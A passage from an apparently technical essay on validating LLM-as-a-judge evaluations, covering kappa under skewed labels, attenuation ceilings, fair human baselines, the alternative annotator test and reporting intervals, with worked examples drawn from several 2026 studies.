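Kappa and raw agreement can also rank judges differently. Suppose each of the three raters cast ten of the 30 B votes. A judge that copied one rater exactly would agree with the panel 87% of the time, less often than the judge that always picks A, but its average Cohen's kappa would be higher (0.26 against 0). So the ceiling for percentage agreement can't simply be converted into a ceiling for kappa.

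If one rater cast all 30 B votes instead, Fleiss' kappa would still be −0.11, because it doesn't depend on which rater cast each vote. Cohen's kappa would be 0 for the two pairs that include this rater. It would be undefined for the other pair, because both raters always say A, so their observed and chance agreement are both 100%.

Real data can be just as lopsided. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five models labeled prompts as requests for code or knowledge. The majority chose "code" for all 320 prompts in one set, and average agreement was 98.9%. Fleiss' kappa was uninformative because chance agreement was almost 100%. A sixth model that always answered "code" would have matched more than 99% of the individual labels.

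### Does kappa punish skewed labels too much?

Many statisticians consider it a defect of kappa that it can be low when agreement is high. Gwet's *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* cites work from 1990 showing that kappa can be "unduly low" when raters agree almost perfectly. If all 100 items in the skewed example really are A, then 90% of the votes and every majority label are correct, and a kappa of −0.11 would describe those labels poorly.

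The validation sets in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) are skewed by design, so the paper leaves out Cohen's kappa and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. With two labels, PABAK sets chance agreement at 50% regardless of how often raters use each label, so it gives 0.60 for both sets of items above. AC1 lowers its estimate of chance agreement as labels become more skewed. It gives 0.60 for the balanced set and 0.76 for the skewed one, which reverses kappa's ranking.

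PABAK is the two-label case of an older coefficient, S, which assumes that chance would produce every available label equally often. Artstein and Poesio explain that researchers can therefore raise S by adding labels that nobody uses. With 80% agreement, S is 0.60 for two labels and 0.70 with an unused third label.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa. Raters who give almost everything the common label without thinking will agree often and usually be right, so the real test is whether they agree on the rare label. They show that when one label is rare and two raters use it equally often, kappa roughly equals the share of one rater's rare labels that the other also gave. If two people each flag four of 100 replies as harmful, and two of those replies are the same, they agree on 96% of replies, but kappa is 0.48. Kappa is the more relevant figure if the judge is meant to find harmful replies.

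However, that figure depends on very few replies. If one rater had also flagged a third reply that the other flagged, agreement would rise by only one point, to 97%, but Fleiss' kappa would jump to 0.65. Nakamura and colleagues had the same problem in their replications, which used 100 texts per study. In four studies where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, human coders agreed more than 85% of the time, yet alpha was below 0.45.

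A low kappa on skewed labels is a reason to doubt that the raters can recognise the rare label, but it doesn't prove that most labels are wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, pairwise kappas and raw agreement together, so readers can see when skew is responsible for a low coefficient. Even on MT-Bench, a familiar benchmark, the raw match rate was 34 to 41 points above Cohen's kappa for all 21 judges that *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested.

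Fixed thresholds don't settle whether raters agree well enough, because the thresholds conflict. A widely used scale labels any kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", while Krippendorff's later work treats 0.80 as the minimum for serious use. A kappa of 0.71 is therefore "substantial" on that scale but below Krippendorff's minimum.

### Adding the judge to the panel

Some researchers add the judge to the human panel and compute a single alpha for the mixed group. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) does this to test whether a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated grading, uses the same method to avoid merging several plausible human ratings into one "correct" score.

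That is a good reason not to use a single correct score, but a joint alpha makes the comparison less clear. It treats all raters as interchangeable, while the study is meant to test whether the judge is interchangeable with a person.

Three people and a judge make six pairs, three of which include the judge, so joint agreement is the simple average of human-human and judge-human agreement. A joint figure of 75% could come from 90% human-human and 60% judge-human agreement, or from 70% and 80% respectively. If the pooled labels are balanced, Fleiss' kappa is 0.50 in both cases, even though the judge is much worse than a typical rater in the first case and better in the second.

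A poor judge is also easier to miss on a large panel, because with n people and one judge, the judge is in only 2/(n + 1) of the pairs. If nine people agree with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 60% of the time, joint agreement is still 76%.

*PRAIB* (2026), which tests models as peer reviewers, computes alpha with and without the model. If alpha falls when the model is added, the paper concludes that the model's ratings diverge from the human reviewers'. If alpha stays the same or rises, it concludes that the model is at least as consistent with the panel as the reviewers are. GPT-5 did well on this test and DeepSeek did worst. Comparing the two alphas is more useful than reporting only one for the humans and model together, but adding a judge also changes the label frequencies and therefore the estimate of chance agreement. In the skewed example above, adding the judge that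 always says A raises Fleiss' kappa from −0.11 to −0.08.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* also tries replacing two human raters at once. On a panel of three, that would leave no human pair, and one of the three pairs would compare two automated ratings. Models can agree with each other for reasons that people don't share. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found an average kappa of 0.445 between model judges comparing answers to health questions, but 0.128 between the judges and people. *Rubric-Based AES* also runs the alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues, which keeps the human and model comparisons separate.

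Agreement between the judge and people is easier to interpret when it is reported separately from agreement among people. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang and colleagues report 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and people, compared with 88.9% and 0.76 between people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report consistency among 12 people, consistency among six models, and agreement between the two groups. Both groups were highly reliable on all three grading scales, but agreement between them was lower. It was highest on a scale of 0 to 5 and lowest on a scale of 0 to 10. A joint coefficient would have mixed the difference between the groups with the agreement within each group.

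### Correlations and Spearman's limit

Scores out of 100 rarely match exactly, so researchers often use the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 when the scores fit a rising line perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It ignores constant differences, so a judge that scores every answer 20 points higher than a person does has a correlation of 1 with that person.

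Random error lowers a correlation, an effect called attenuation. Charles Spearman worked out its size in 1904. Suppose each rating is the sum of an error and a true score, which is the average that the whole pool of raters would give. The errors must be unrelated to the true scores, to each other and to the judge's scores, and equally large for every rater. If two raters correlate at r, each correlates with the true score at √r, because r is the product of their two correlations with the true score.

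A perfect judge would always give the true score, so its correlation with one rater would be √r, the highest any judge could reach under these assumptions. Since r is less than 1, √r is larger than r, so human-human correlation, like human-human agreement, is not an upper limit.

Averaging several raters cancels part of their error. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n raters, which is the correlation it would have with the average of n other raters from the same pool:

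reliability of the average = n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

A perfect judge's correlation with the raters' average score is the square root of that average's reliability. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses this square root as its human noise ceiling and checks it by splitting raters into two groups of four and correlating the groups' averages. The ceilings from the two methods matched to within 0.005.

*An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* derives the result that unrelated errors make the observed correlation smaller than the true one. Adding raters raises the ceiling on judge-human agreement, but adding items only makes the estimate of the observed correlation more precise and leaves the error in each rating unchanged.

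The word "ceiling" is ambiguous because papers use it for both a perfect judge's score and a typical person's. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used the average of 80 trained raters to score spoken fluency. A single rater's reliability was 0.371, and the average's was 0.979. A perfect model would correlate with the average at 0.99, whereas a single rater is expected to correlate with it at 0.60. The "single-human ceiling" in the title is the 0.60, which a good model can exceed. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) estimates both ceilings, one for a model with as much random error as a person and one for a model with none.

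### Five judges and three raters

Mukherjee and colleagues had five models score answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people had also scored each of the 1,182 answers. On task quality, which covers whether an answer meets checkable requirements, the models' scores correlated with individual raters' scores at 0.418 on average, and the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.474. The paper reports the models' correlation as 88% of the inter-human level.

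Two raters correlate at 0.474, but a perfect judge could reach 0.69 (√0.474) against one rater and 0.85 against the average of three, whose reliability is 0.73. The judges reached about 61% of the limit for one rater, which is fairly close to a typical person's score but far below the limit.

When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the three-rater average instead, the correlation rose to 0.519 because the target was less noisy, not because the judges had improved. The new correlation is higher than the 0.474 between people, but it is still 61% of the limit, which is now 0.85. The match between the two percentages suggests that the formula describes these ratings well.

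| Raters averaged | Reliability of the average | Perfect judge | Another human rater | Judge at 61% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

A fair comparison scores the judge and a human rater against the same target. Mukherjee and colleagues held out one rater at a time and compared that rater and the judges with the average of the other two raters. Their reported angles convert to correlations of about 0.55 for the held-out rater and 0.49 for the judges, as predicted in the table. The best single judge scored slightly higher than the held-out rater.

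The judges did much worse on the study's two subjective measures. Their correlation with people was 0.207 for linguistic acceptability, where the limit was about 0.60, and 0.239 for hallucinations, where the limit was nearly the same. They correlated with each other at about 0.35 on both measures, almost as highly as people did with each other. The judges evidently shared preferences that people didn't, because if they had nothing in common beyond what they shared with the human raters, two of them would correlate at only about 0.12 on acceptability and 0.16 on hallucinations.

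Averaging judges doesn't remove an error they share. On task quality, the average of two judges was slightly closer to the two-rater target than a held-out person was. On the subjective measures, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would not get as close as a held-out person.

### What averaging nine raters does

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from a small language model on a scale of 0 to 100. Their average pairwise correlation was 0.967, so individual scores contained little error, and averaging removed most of it. The reliability of the nine-person average was 0.996, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If raters correlated at 0.474, the average of nine would have a reliability of only 0.89, and reaching 0.996 would take about 280 raters.

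Tiwari's two judges, both small, older models, correlated with the human average at 0.275 and 0.340. Noise in the human scores limited the correlation to about 0.998, so it explains almost none of the shortfall. The judge with the 0.275 correlation also scored answers 23 points too high on average. Subtracting 23 points from all its scores would remove that bias but wouldn't change its correlation.

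The average of many raters' scores can be highly reliable even when individual raters don't agree closely. For the 80 fluency raters, reliability was 0.979 for the averaged scores but 0.371 for a single rater. Tiwari's raters had a similar reliability for their averaged scores, but they also agreed closely as individuals. Readers therefore need to know whether a reported reliability describes one rater or the average of many.

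### When the limits are unreliable

Errors that raters share, such as the suspected bias toward long answers among AlpacaEval's workers, violate Spearman's assumptions without lowering r. In the formula, such a bias counts as part of the true score, so a judge with the same bias scores well. A judge trained on one rater's past scores may reproduce that person's quirks and exceed the supposed limit against that rater. A judge can also exceed the limit by luck in a small sample.

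The limit is particularly uncertain when r is close to zero. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. Splitting the workers into random halves gave a median correlation of 0.049 between the halves' averages. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to a reliability of 0.093 for the full sample, which limits a judge's correlation to about 0.30. But the reported interval for the half-sample correlation runs from 0.010 to 0.087, which would put the limit between 0.14 and 0.40.

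The limit also depends on the level of averaging. When the researchers grouped the same kind of ratings into broad job families, the estimated reliability was 0.731, which implies a limit of about 0.85. They call the occupation-level figure "assumption-dependent context, not a universal ceiling", partly because it mixes disagreement between workers with differences between the tasks sampled for each occupation. Several people would have to rate the same response to separate the two.

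## Choosing the human baseline for a judge

A judge's agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score on the same task. For a fair comparison, researchers must score the judge and the person on the same items and against the same kind of human label, which can be either one rater's label or the majority label of several raters.

### How a change of target creates a lead

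In the earlier example, 80% of raters would label an item A and 20% would label it B, so two raters agree 68% of the time. A judge that behaves exactly like an ordinary rater also agrees with individual raters 68% of the time. But it agrees with the majority label of three raters about 74% of the time, because a majority is easier to predict than an individual. Comparing that 74% with the human-human figure of 68% makes the judge look six points better than a human rater when it is no better.

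| Who gives the label | Against one other rater | Against the majority of three others | Against the majority of five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rater, or a judge like one | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| Judge that says A 75% of the time | 65% | 70% | 72% |
| Judge that always says A | 80% | 90% | 94% |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. The judge in the middle row scores lower than an ordinary rater in every column, yet its 70% agreement with a majority of three is higher than the raters' 68% agreement with each other.

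The opposite mistake is to score each rater against a majority that includes that rater's own vote. On a three-person panel, a rater matches the majority on this item 84% of the time. The judge that behaves like an ordinary rater matches it 74% of the time, so it seems ten points worse. AlpacaEval's leave-one-out scoring avoids both mistakes.

Even in a fair comparison, the size of a judge's lead over a human rater depends on the target. The judge that always picks A leads an ordinary rater by 12 points when the target is individual raters and by 16 when it is the majority of three, so leads from studies with different targets aren't comparable.

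### Consensus labels on one side only

Recent validation studies often measure judges and humans against different targets. In their study of scientific laws, Huang and colleagues compared each judge with the majority label of five experts, but compared the experts with each other in pairs. They considered the judges reliable because each judge's kappa fell within the range of kappas for the ten expert pairs.

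We can estimate the kappa a sixth expert would have had against the same majority. If every item were either unanimous or a toss-up, matching the majority would be no easier than matching one expert, so the sixth expert's kappa would be about equal to the average pairwise kappa. If all items were equally hard, the majority would contain almost none of the experts' individual errors, and the sixth expert's kappa would be close to the square root of the pairwise kappa. These estimates are rough and assume fairly balanced labels.

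| Decision | Judge with majority of five | Average expert pair | Range of expert pairs | Estimate for a sixth expert with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a formula from memory match the published one? | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62–0.88 | 0.76–0.87 |
| Is a formula scientifically valid? | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.87–0.93 |
| How much of a hidden equation did the model recover? | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 | 0.84–0.92 |

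Each judge is near or below the bottom of its estimated range, so the judges may be somewhat worse than a typical expert. The margins of error (±0.11 for the first judge's kappa and ±0.05 for the other two) are too wide to be sure. Falling within the range of expert pairs is also a lenient standard, since the judge of scientific validity met it with a score of 0.82, which only equals the agreement of the pair of experts who agreed least.

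Huang and colleagues also made a matched comparison between the judge and each expert separately, and report kappas from 0.66 to 0.88. Averaging those kappas for each decision and comparing the result with the average for expert pairs would have been a better test than the one they relied on.

Consensus labels that raters reach by discussion cause a similar problem. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied how chatbots respond to users with signs of psychosis. Two people checked 64 replies against seven yes-or-no safety criteria, making 448 decisions each, and their kappa was 0.80. They then discussed every disagreement and agreed on one label for each. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of 0.75 with the consensus labels.

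The judge seems to fall short of the humans by 0.05, but the real gap may be larger. On a disputed yes-or-no decision, any judge matches exactly one of the two raters, whether or not it matches the consensus label. If the judge took the consensus side on half of the disputed decisions, its average kappa with the individual raters would also be about 0.75. If it took the consensus side on all of them, that average would be about 0.65. The raters' agreement with the consensus can't serve as the baseline, because the raters set the consensus themselves. For a human baseline, Reese and colleagues would have needed a third person to label the replies independently.

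*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks AI agents that explain parts of small neural networks, using a deliberately strict scoring rule. When two human raters gave an explanation different scores, the lower one counted, and the same rule applied to the two model judges. The humans' kappa with each other was 0.83 for explanations of single components and 0.96 for descriptions of the whole task. Kappa between the models' lower score and the humans' lower score was 0.76 and 0.80, respectively. A matching human baseline would compare the lower score from one pair of people with the lower score from another pair, which requires four raters. There were also only 40 task descriptions to score, from four agents on ten tasks, so if the labels were balanced, the difference between 0.96 and 0.80 is about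 one disagreement versus four.

### Individuals on both sides

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang and colleagues scored the judge against each rater separately, so the judge's 86.7% agreement with the raters (156 of 180 labels) is directly comparable to the raters' 88.9% agreement with each other (80 of 90 replies).

The counts also show where the judge went wrong. The raters disagreed on 10 replies, and because the answer was yes or no, the judge matched exactly one of them each time, for 10 matches. Its other 146 matches came from the 80 replies on which the raters agreed, at two matches per reply, so it matched both raters on 73 of those replies and contradicted both on seven. The ceiling was 170 matches out of 180, or 94.4%.

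With two raters and two labels, every judge gets half credit on a disputed item, so only the agreed items can distinguish a good judge from a bad one. In the second round of the study, which had 20 replies per rule, the judge agreed with the raters 92.5% of the time on the rule against expressing emotions, and the raters agreed with each other 85% of the time. On the rule against inventing personal details, the figures were 97.5% and 95%. Both judge scores were at the ceiling, because the judge matched the raters on every reply they agreed about. We can't tell from these data how it would do on a reply where a third rater broke the tie.

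The judge agreed with the raters least often on deference and flattery, at 70% for each. The two raters agreed with each other on 18 of the 20 flattery replies, and the judge contradicted them on five of those 18. Across the second round, the judge agreed with the raters 82.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% between raters.

### What beating the average human shows

*Judge's Verdict*, published in October 2025, also measures agreement between individual raters. Three experts and 54 model judges scored the 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well each matched a reference answer. In the first step, 36 judges met the required correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Han and colleagues then averaged each judge's kappa with the three experts and compared it with the kappas between pairs of experts, which averaged 0.801.

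Each judge's z-score was its distance from the human average divided by the standard deviation of the three human pairs. A judge within one standard deviation of the average counted as "human-like", and one more than a standard deviation above it counted as "super-consistent". The top tier consisted of 23 human-like judges and four super-consistent ones.

The lead of these four judges is small. The highest, Mixtral 8x22B, had a kappa of 0.813, which is 0.012 above the human average. If nearly all of the experts' disagreements were two against one, a judge that always gave the majority score would have reached about 0.90. So the best judge was much closer to a typical expert than to the ceiling. Only five of the 54 judges scored above 0.801.

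The border between the two categories is also unreliable. GPT-4.5, with a kappa of 0.806, counts as human-like, while Bagel 34B, with a slightly lower kappa of 0.804, counts as super-consistent. Han and colleagues explain that the human average used for the z-score varies with the judge under test. That average must often have been below 0.801, because a judge with a kappa of 0.780 received a z-score of almost zero. The number of super-consistent judges also depends on the cutoff, which was one standard deviation. A cutoff of half a standard deviation gives six, and a cutoff of one and a half gives none.

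The standard deviation across the three human pairs describes how much these experts differed from each other. It doesn't measure how much the judge's lead would change with a different sample of answers, and the paper gives no interval for that. If chance agreement was around 40%, the standard error of a single pair's kappa would be about 0.012, as large as the best judge's lead. The highest of 54 scores also probably benefited from luck.

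A judge might clearly beat the average human only because one unusual rater lowers that average. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with an exam on which a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but does worse than two of the three people.

The same thing can happen with agreement. Suppose two raters agree with each other 90% of the time, and each agrees with a third rater 75% of the time. Human-human agreement then averages 80%. A judge that behaves like either of the first two raters will agree with each of them 90% of the time and with the third 75% of the time, for an average of 85%. The judge exceeds the human average by five points even though it is no better than the first two raters.

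Comparing the judge with one rater at a time removes this illusion. The first rater and the judge both score 82.5% against the second and third raters. The third rater scores 75% against the first two, while the judge scores 90%. Overall, the judge ties with the first and second raters and scores higher than the third.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test works as follows:

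1. Leave out one rater. For each item that this person labelled, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the person, and the share who gave the same label as the judge.
2. Give the judge a win if its share is at least as high as the person's, and give the person a win if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. A tie is a win for both.
3. Work out the proportion of items that each side won, and subtract a margin, ε, from the person's proportion because human labels cost more. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
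4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's proportion is significantly higher than the person's reduced proportion.
5. Repeat the process for every rater, then correct for having run several tests. The recommended correction (Benjamini–Yekutieli) keeps the expected share of false rejections to 5%, even though the tests share data. With three raters, the judge beats all three if the largest p-value is at most 0.027, or two of them if the second-smallest is at most 0.018.
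6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the proportion of raters the judge beat. A judge passes if this is at least a half, so on a panel of three it must beat two people.

Here is what happens when three raters label an item A, A and B:

| Rater left out | Remaining labels | Judge says A | Judge says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | A, B | Tie | Tie |
| Second A | A, B | Tie | Tie |
| B | A, A | Judge wins outright | Tie, since neither matches anyone |

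With three raters and two labels, a judge scores lower than the left-out rater only when it contradicts a unanimous panel, so it never scores lower on an item that splits the raters. It scores higher only when it sides with the majority against the left-out rater.

So if all three raters label every item, the average difference between the judge's proportion of wins and the raters' equals judge-human agreement minus human-human agreement. With the margin ε at 0.2, a judge can pass while agreeing with the experts up to 20 percentage points less often than they agree with each other, given enough items. For example, if human-human agreement is 80%, a judge at 65% could pass.

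Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing judges by their average advantage probability, which is the proportion of items on which a judge wins or ties against a rater, averaged over the raters. A judge that always gives the majority label earns the maximum score of 1, by the proof described earlier.

But it isn't always the only optimal strategy. In the table, the judge that says B also ties every round and gets the maximum score. In the earlier set of 100 items, 70 were unanimous and 30 were split 2–1. A judge that matched every unanimous panel but sided with the dissenter on every split item would have an advantage probability of 1 and agree with raters 80% of the time. A judge that always followed the majority would have the same advantage probability but 90% agreement. The plain agreement score is therefore more informative for panels of three with two labels.

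### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight of them. All six passed when the task was to predict the star rating in a restaurant review, and GPT-4o beat all four trained annotators of climate news. Results could vary within a single dataset. On skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

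None of the models passed on SummEval, in which three experts rated summaries from 1 to 5, or on the MT-Bench data. SummEval had ample data, with 6,400 ratings from each expert. The models failed partly because they used the scale differently from the experts, who gave 89% of summaries a 5 for factual consistency, while most of the models did so only about 30% of the time. When the prompt included four examples with human scores, two models reached an average winning rate above one half in repeated samples.

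Mistral 7B, the weakest model, had the highest advantage probability on SummEval, although its scores barely correlated with the experts' (0.12). It gave a 5 for consistency almost as often as the experts did. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass the test on the consistency question. They suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels when the labels are this uneven.

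MT-Bench was the only dataset on which no model passed with any of the prompts. Calderon and colleagues used 120 comparisons from three experts, keeping only items that at least two people had labelled. Each expert had labelled 82 items on average, and most items had just two labels, so leaving out one rater usually left a single person as the target. The experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time and had an advantage probability of 0.77, but it didn't beat any of the three experts. (Because ties count as wins for both sides, an advantage probability above 0.5 doesn't mean that a judge is ahead.)

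The models may have failed because they were worse than the experts, or because the test had too few items to show otherwise. As a rough calculation, suppose a judge is exactly as good as an expert, winning outright on 15% of items and losing outright on 15%. With 82 items, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, so the margin of 0.2 is more than three standard errors and the judge will usually pass. A judge that is ten points worse than the expert is still within the margin, but by less than two standard errors, so it will usually fail. Low statistical power could therefore explain the failure of a judge somewhat worse than the experts, but it is a poor explanation for the failure of one that was just as good.

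Repeated samples of 100 items support the same conclusion. GPT-4o's average winning rate on MT-Bench was 0.16 with plain instructions and 0.40 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. The higher rate is not far from passing. The data suggest that these models were probably a little worse than the experts on this task, but they provide almost no evidence about judges in use at the end of 2026.

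### Which people, and how large a margin?

A judge can pass because the raters are poor. In one of the ten datasets, crowd workers chose among 16 relationships between two words, such as "shark" and "sharp", and agreed with each other only 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched their majority label 38% of the time, yet it passed. The result suggests that GPT-4o could replace a crowd worker on this task, but not that its labels are good.

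Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit this by choosing weak raters. They ask researchers to report who the raters were, how they were trained, and how often they agreed. When agreement is low, they recommend using more items and a margin of 0.1 or less.

If researchers trust one expert but can't afford more, they can use the expert's labels as the target and recruit less qualified people as the baseline. They then test whether the judge or a non-expert agrees more with the expert. This follows the same-target rule, though again the judge will look better if the non-experts are careless.

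The choice of margin often decides whether a judge passes. When Calderon and colleagues tested four models with different margins (ε), nearly all passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly all failed with ε below 0.05. A "pass" therefore means little without the margin. An interval for the difference between the two agreement scores is more useful, because readers can compare it with whatever shortfall they are willing to accept.

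### What a study should report

Publishing every vote, with an anonymous code for each rater and the judge's label beside it, lets anyone recalculate the results. If that isn't possible, a few counts are often enough. With three raters and two labels, four numbers determine both agreement scores, the ceiling and an interval for the difference. Here is an invented example with 100 items:

| Panel | Judge's label | Items | Judge's score minus raters' score, per item |
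|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Same as the panel | 66 | 0 |
| Unanimous | Different | 4 | −1 |
| Split 2–1 | Same as the majority | 22 | +1/3 |
| Split 2–1 | Same as the dissenter | 8 | 0 |

A complete report might read: "Each of 100 items had three raters, and 30 items split 2–1. Human-human agreement was 80.0%, judge-human agreement was 83.3%, and the ceiling was 90.0%. The judge's lead was 3.3 points (95% interval −1.6 to 8.3)." If panels differ in size, the report should also give the number of items for each panel size, and both agreement scores should cover only items with at least two raters.

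Researchers can get the interval by bootstrapping the items, keeping each item's votes and the judge's label together. They calculate the difference between the two scores in each of several thousand samples and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. For a plain average like this one, the usual formula based on the standard deviation of the last column gives almost the same answer.

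Resampling both scores together matters because they depend on the same items. In the first round of *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge's agreement was 2.2 points lower than the raters'. The 95% interval for this difference, calculated from the counts, runs from −8.9 to +4.5 points. Treating the two percentages as if they came from separate studies would widen the interval to between −11 and +7 points.

Huang and colleagues say their *EUDAIMONIA* judge agrees with the raters about as well as the raters agree with each other. The interval fits that description, but it also fits a judge that is eight points worse. In the second round, the difference was −4.4 points (interval −10 to +1). The same 180 replies were enough to show that another judge, GPT-5.4, was clearly worse than a human rater, with a difference of −15 points (interval −22 to −8).

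Huang and colleagues already used this method in the scientific-laws study to compare GPT-6 with GPT-5.5. They resampled their 118 problems 20,000 times, keeping both models' scores for each problem together. GPT-6 was 14.2 points better at recovering hidden equations, with an interval from 8.9 to 19.7, but its 1.2-point lead in fitting data had an interval from −1.5 to 4.0. The same procedure would work for the difference between their judges and their experts.

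Their study also shows how to handle related labels. The experts made 892 checks of scientific validity on only 135 formulas, and several checks on one formula may go wrong for the same reason. Huang and colleagues therefore resampled whole formulas rather than individual checks. Treating related checks as independent would usually make an interval too narrow.

Resampling only the items treats the raters as fixed. A claim about people in general requires the wider interval described earlier, and three raters are too few to estimate that interval well.

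Precise comparisons take more items than most validation studies use. Judging by the variation in the two rounds of *EUDAIMONIA*, a team would need 450 to 600 items, each with two raters, to estimate the difference between a judge and a person to within three points.

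## Contested items, unanimous items and what the disagreement means

Two judges can have the same agreement score and fail on very different items. In the earlier set of 100 items, the raters split 2–1 on 30 and were unanimous on the other 70. A judge that matched every unanimous panel but sided with the dissenter on every split item would agree with the raters 80% of the time. A judge that sided with every majority but contradicted ten of the unanimous panels would also score 80%. The second judge is more worrying, because on ten items it gives an answer that none of the three raters gave.

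### Why contested items favour a judge

On a 2–1 item with two labels, pairs of raters agree 1/3 of the time, and any judge agrees with the raters at least that often. A judge that picks a label by coin toss agrees with them 1/2 of the time on average, because it is equally likely to match one rater or two.

On unanimous items, by contrast, the raters score 1 and the coin scores 1/2. Over a whole dataset, a coin-tossing judge beats the raters only if they split on more than three quarters of the items, and so agree less often than three coins would. This makes it easy to catch a judge that guesses on every item, but not one that guesses only on the hard items.

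Results from Elangovan and colleagues show the size of this effect. In one of their datasets, three people made a yes-or-no judgment about whether each of 953 texts was consistent with its source. They were unanimous on 66% of the texts. The judge, Llama-3-70B, gave the same answer as the raters on 94% of the unanimous texts and sided with the majority on 74% of the split ones. These figures imply that the raters agreed with each other 77% of the time and that the judge agreed with them 82% of the time. Compared with the raters' agreement with each other, the judge lost about 4 points on the unanimous texts and gained about 8.5 on the split ones. If it had guessed at random on every split text, its overall agreement would still have been about two points higher than the raters'.

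### Sorting items by human agreement

Elangovan and colleagues argue that researchers should group items by how much the raters agreed and report a judge's results for each group. They did this for summary ratings, MT-Bench answers, and sentence pairs from the Stanford corpus and MNLI, a similar collection, in which five people labelled each pair.

Claude 3 Sonnet labelled every MNLI pair 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common answer with the human majority. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the half of the data they call "matched", and the share of items on which the two answers were the same.

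| Raters in the largest group | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha, judge with human majority | Judge matches human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |

Overall, the judge looks as good as a person, but it looks much better on the most contested items and clearly worse on the unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create an illusion that the judge reproduces the majority view. They reason that if it did, its alpha would also approach 1 when people agree perfectly.

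They illustrate the mechanism with a simulation in which each item has two artificial human labels and a third label chosen at random. When the two humans disagree on most items, the random labels seem to correlate with the human labels better than the humans do with each other. As the share of agreed items rises, the random labels become clearly worse. The simulation explains how a poor judge can look good on contested items, but Sonnet's 89% on unanimous items is far from random.

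Sorting items by how much the raters agree can also reveal a specific fault in a judge. On the coherence of summaries, Mistral Large 2 had an alpha of 0.49 with the experts' median rating, not far below the 0.55 between experts. On the 12% of summaries that all three experts rated the same, its alpha was only 0.35. The experts agreed most at the ends of the five-point scale, but Mistral never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, which was the experts' median for over 24% of summaries.

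The MT-Bench groups are too small for firm conclusions. Elangovan and colleagues used three pairs of chatbots and only the comparisons with at least three human votes, which left between 36 and 52 per pair. For Claude-v1 against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 matched 8 of 14 unanimous panels but 16 of 21 majorities on contested items. Across all three pairs, GPT-4 matched unanimous panels more often (40 of 51, or 78%) than contested majorities (39 of 59, or 66%), as one would expect. The 66% is some evidence that GPT-4 usually followed the majority when people disagreed, which couldn't be determined from the original study.

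### What sorting does by itself

The sorting rule fixes the values in the human column of the MNLI table, so they don't measure the quality of the raters. Any 4–1 vote has pairwise agreement of 0.6. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, so the coefficient must be 0.40, and the reported alpha is 0.39. Likewise, the raters score 1.00 on unanimous items because those items were selected for their agreement, and a new rater would score lower.

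Suppose that every item is like the one in the earlier example, which 80% of people would label A, and that a researcher sorts the items by the votes of three raters.

| Panel of three | Share of items | Panel members with each other | Fresh rater with the panel | Judge that always says A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 52% | 100% | 79% | 98% |
| Split 2–1 | 48% | 33% | 56% | 60% |
| All items | 100% | 68% | 68% | 80% |

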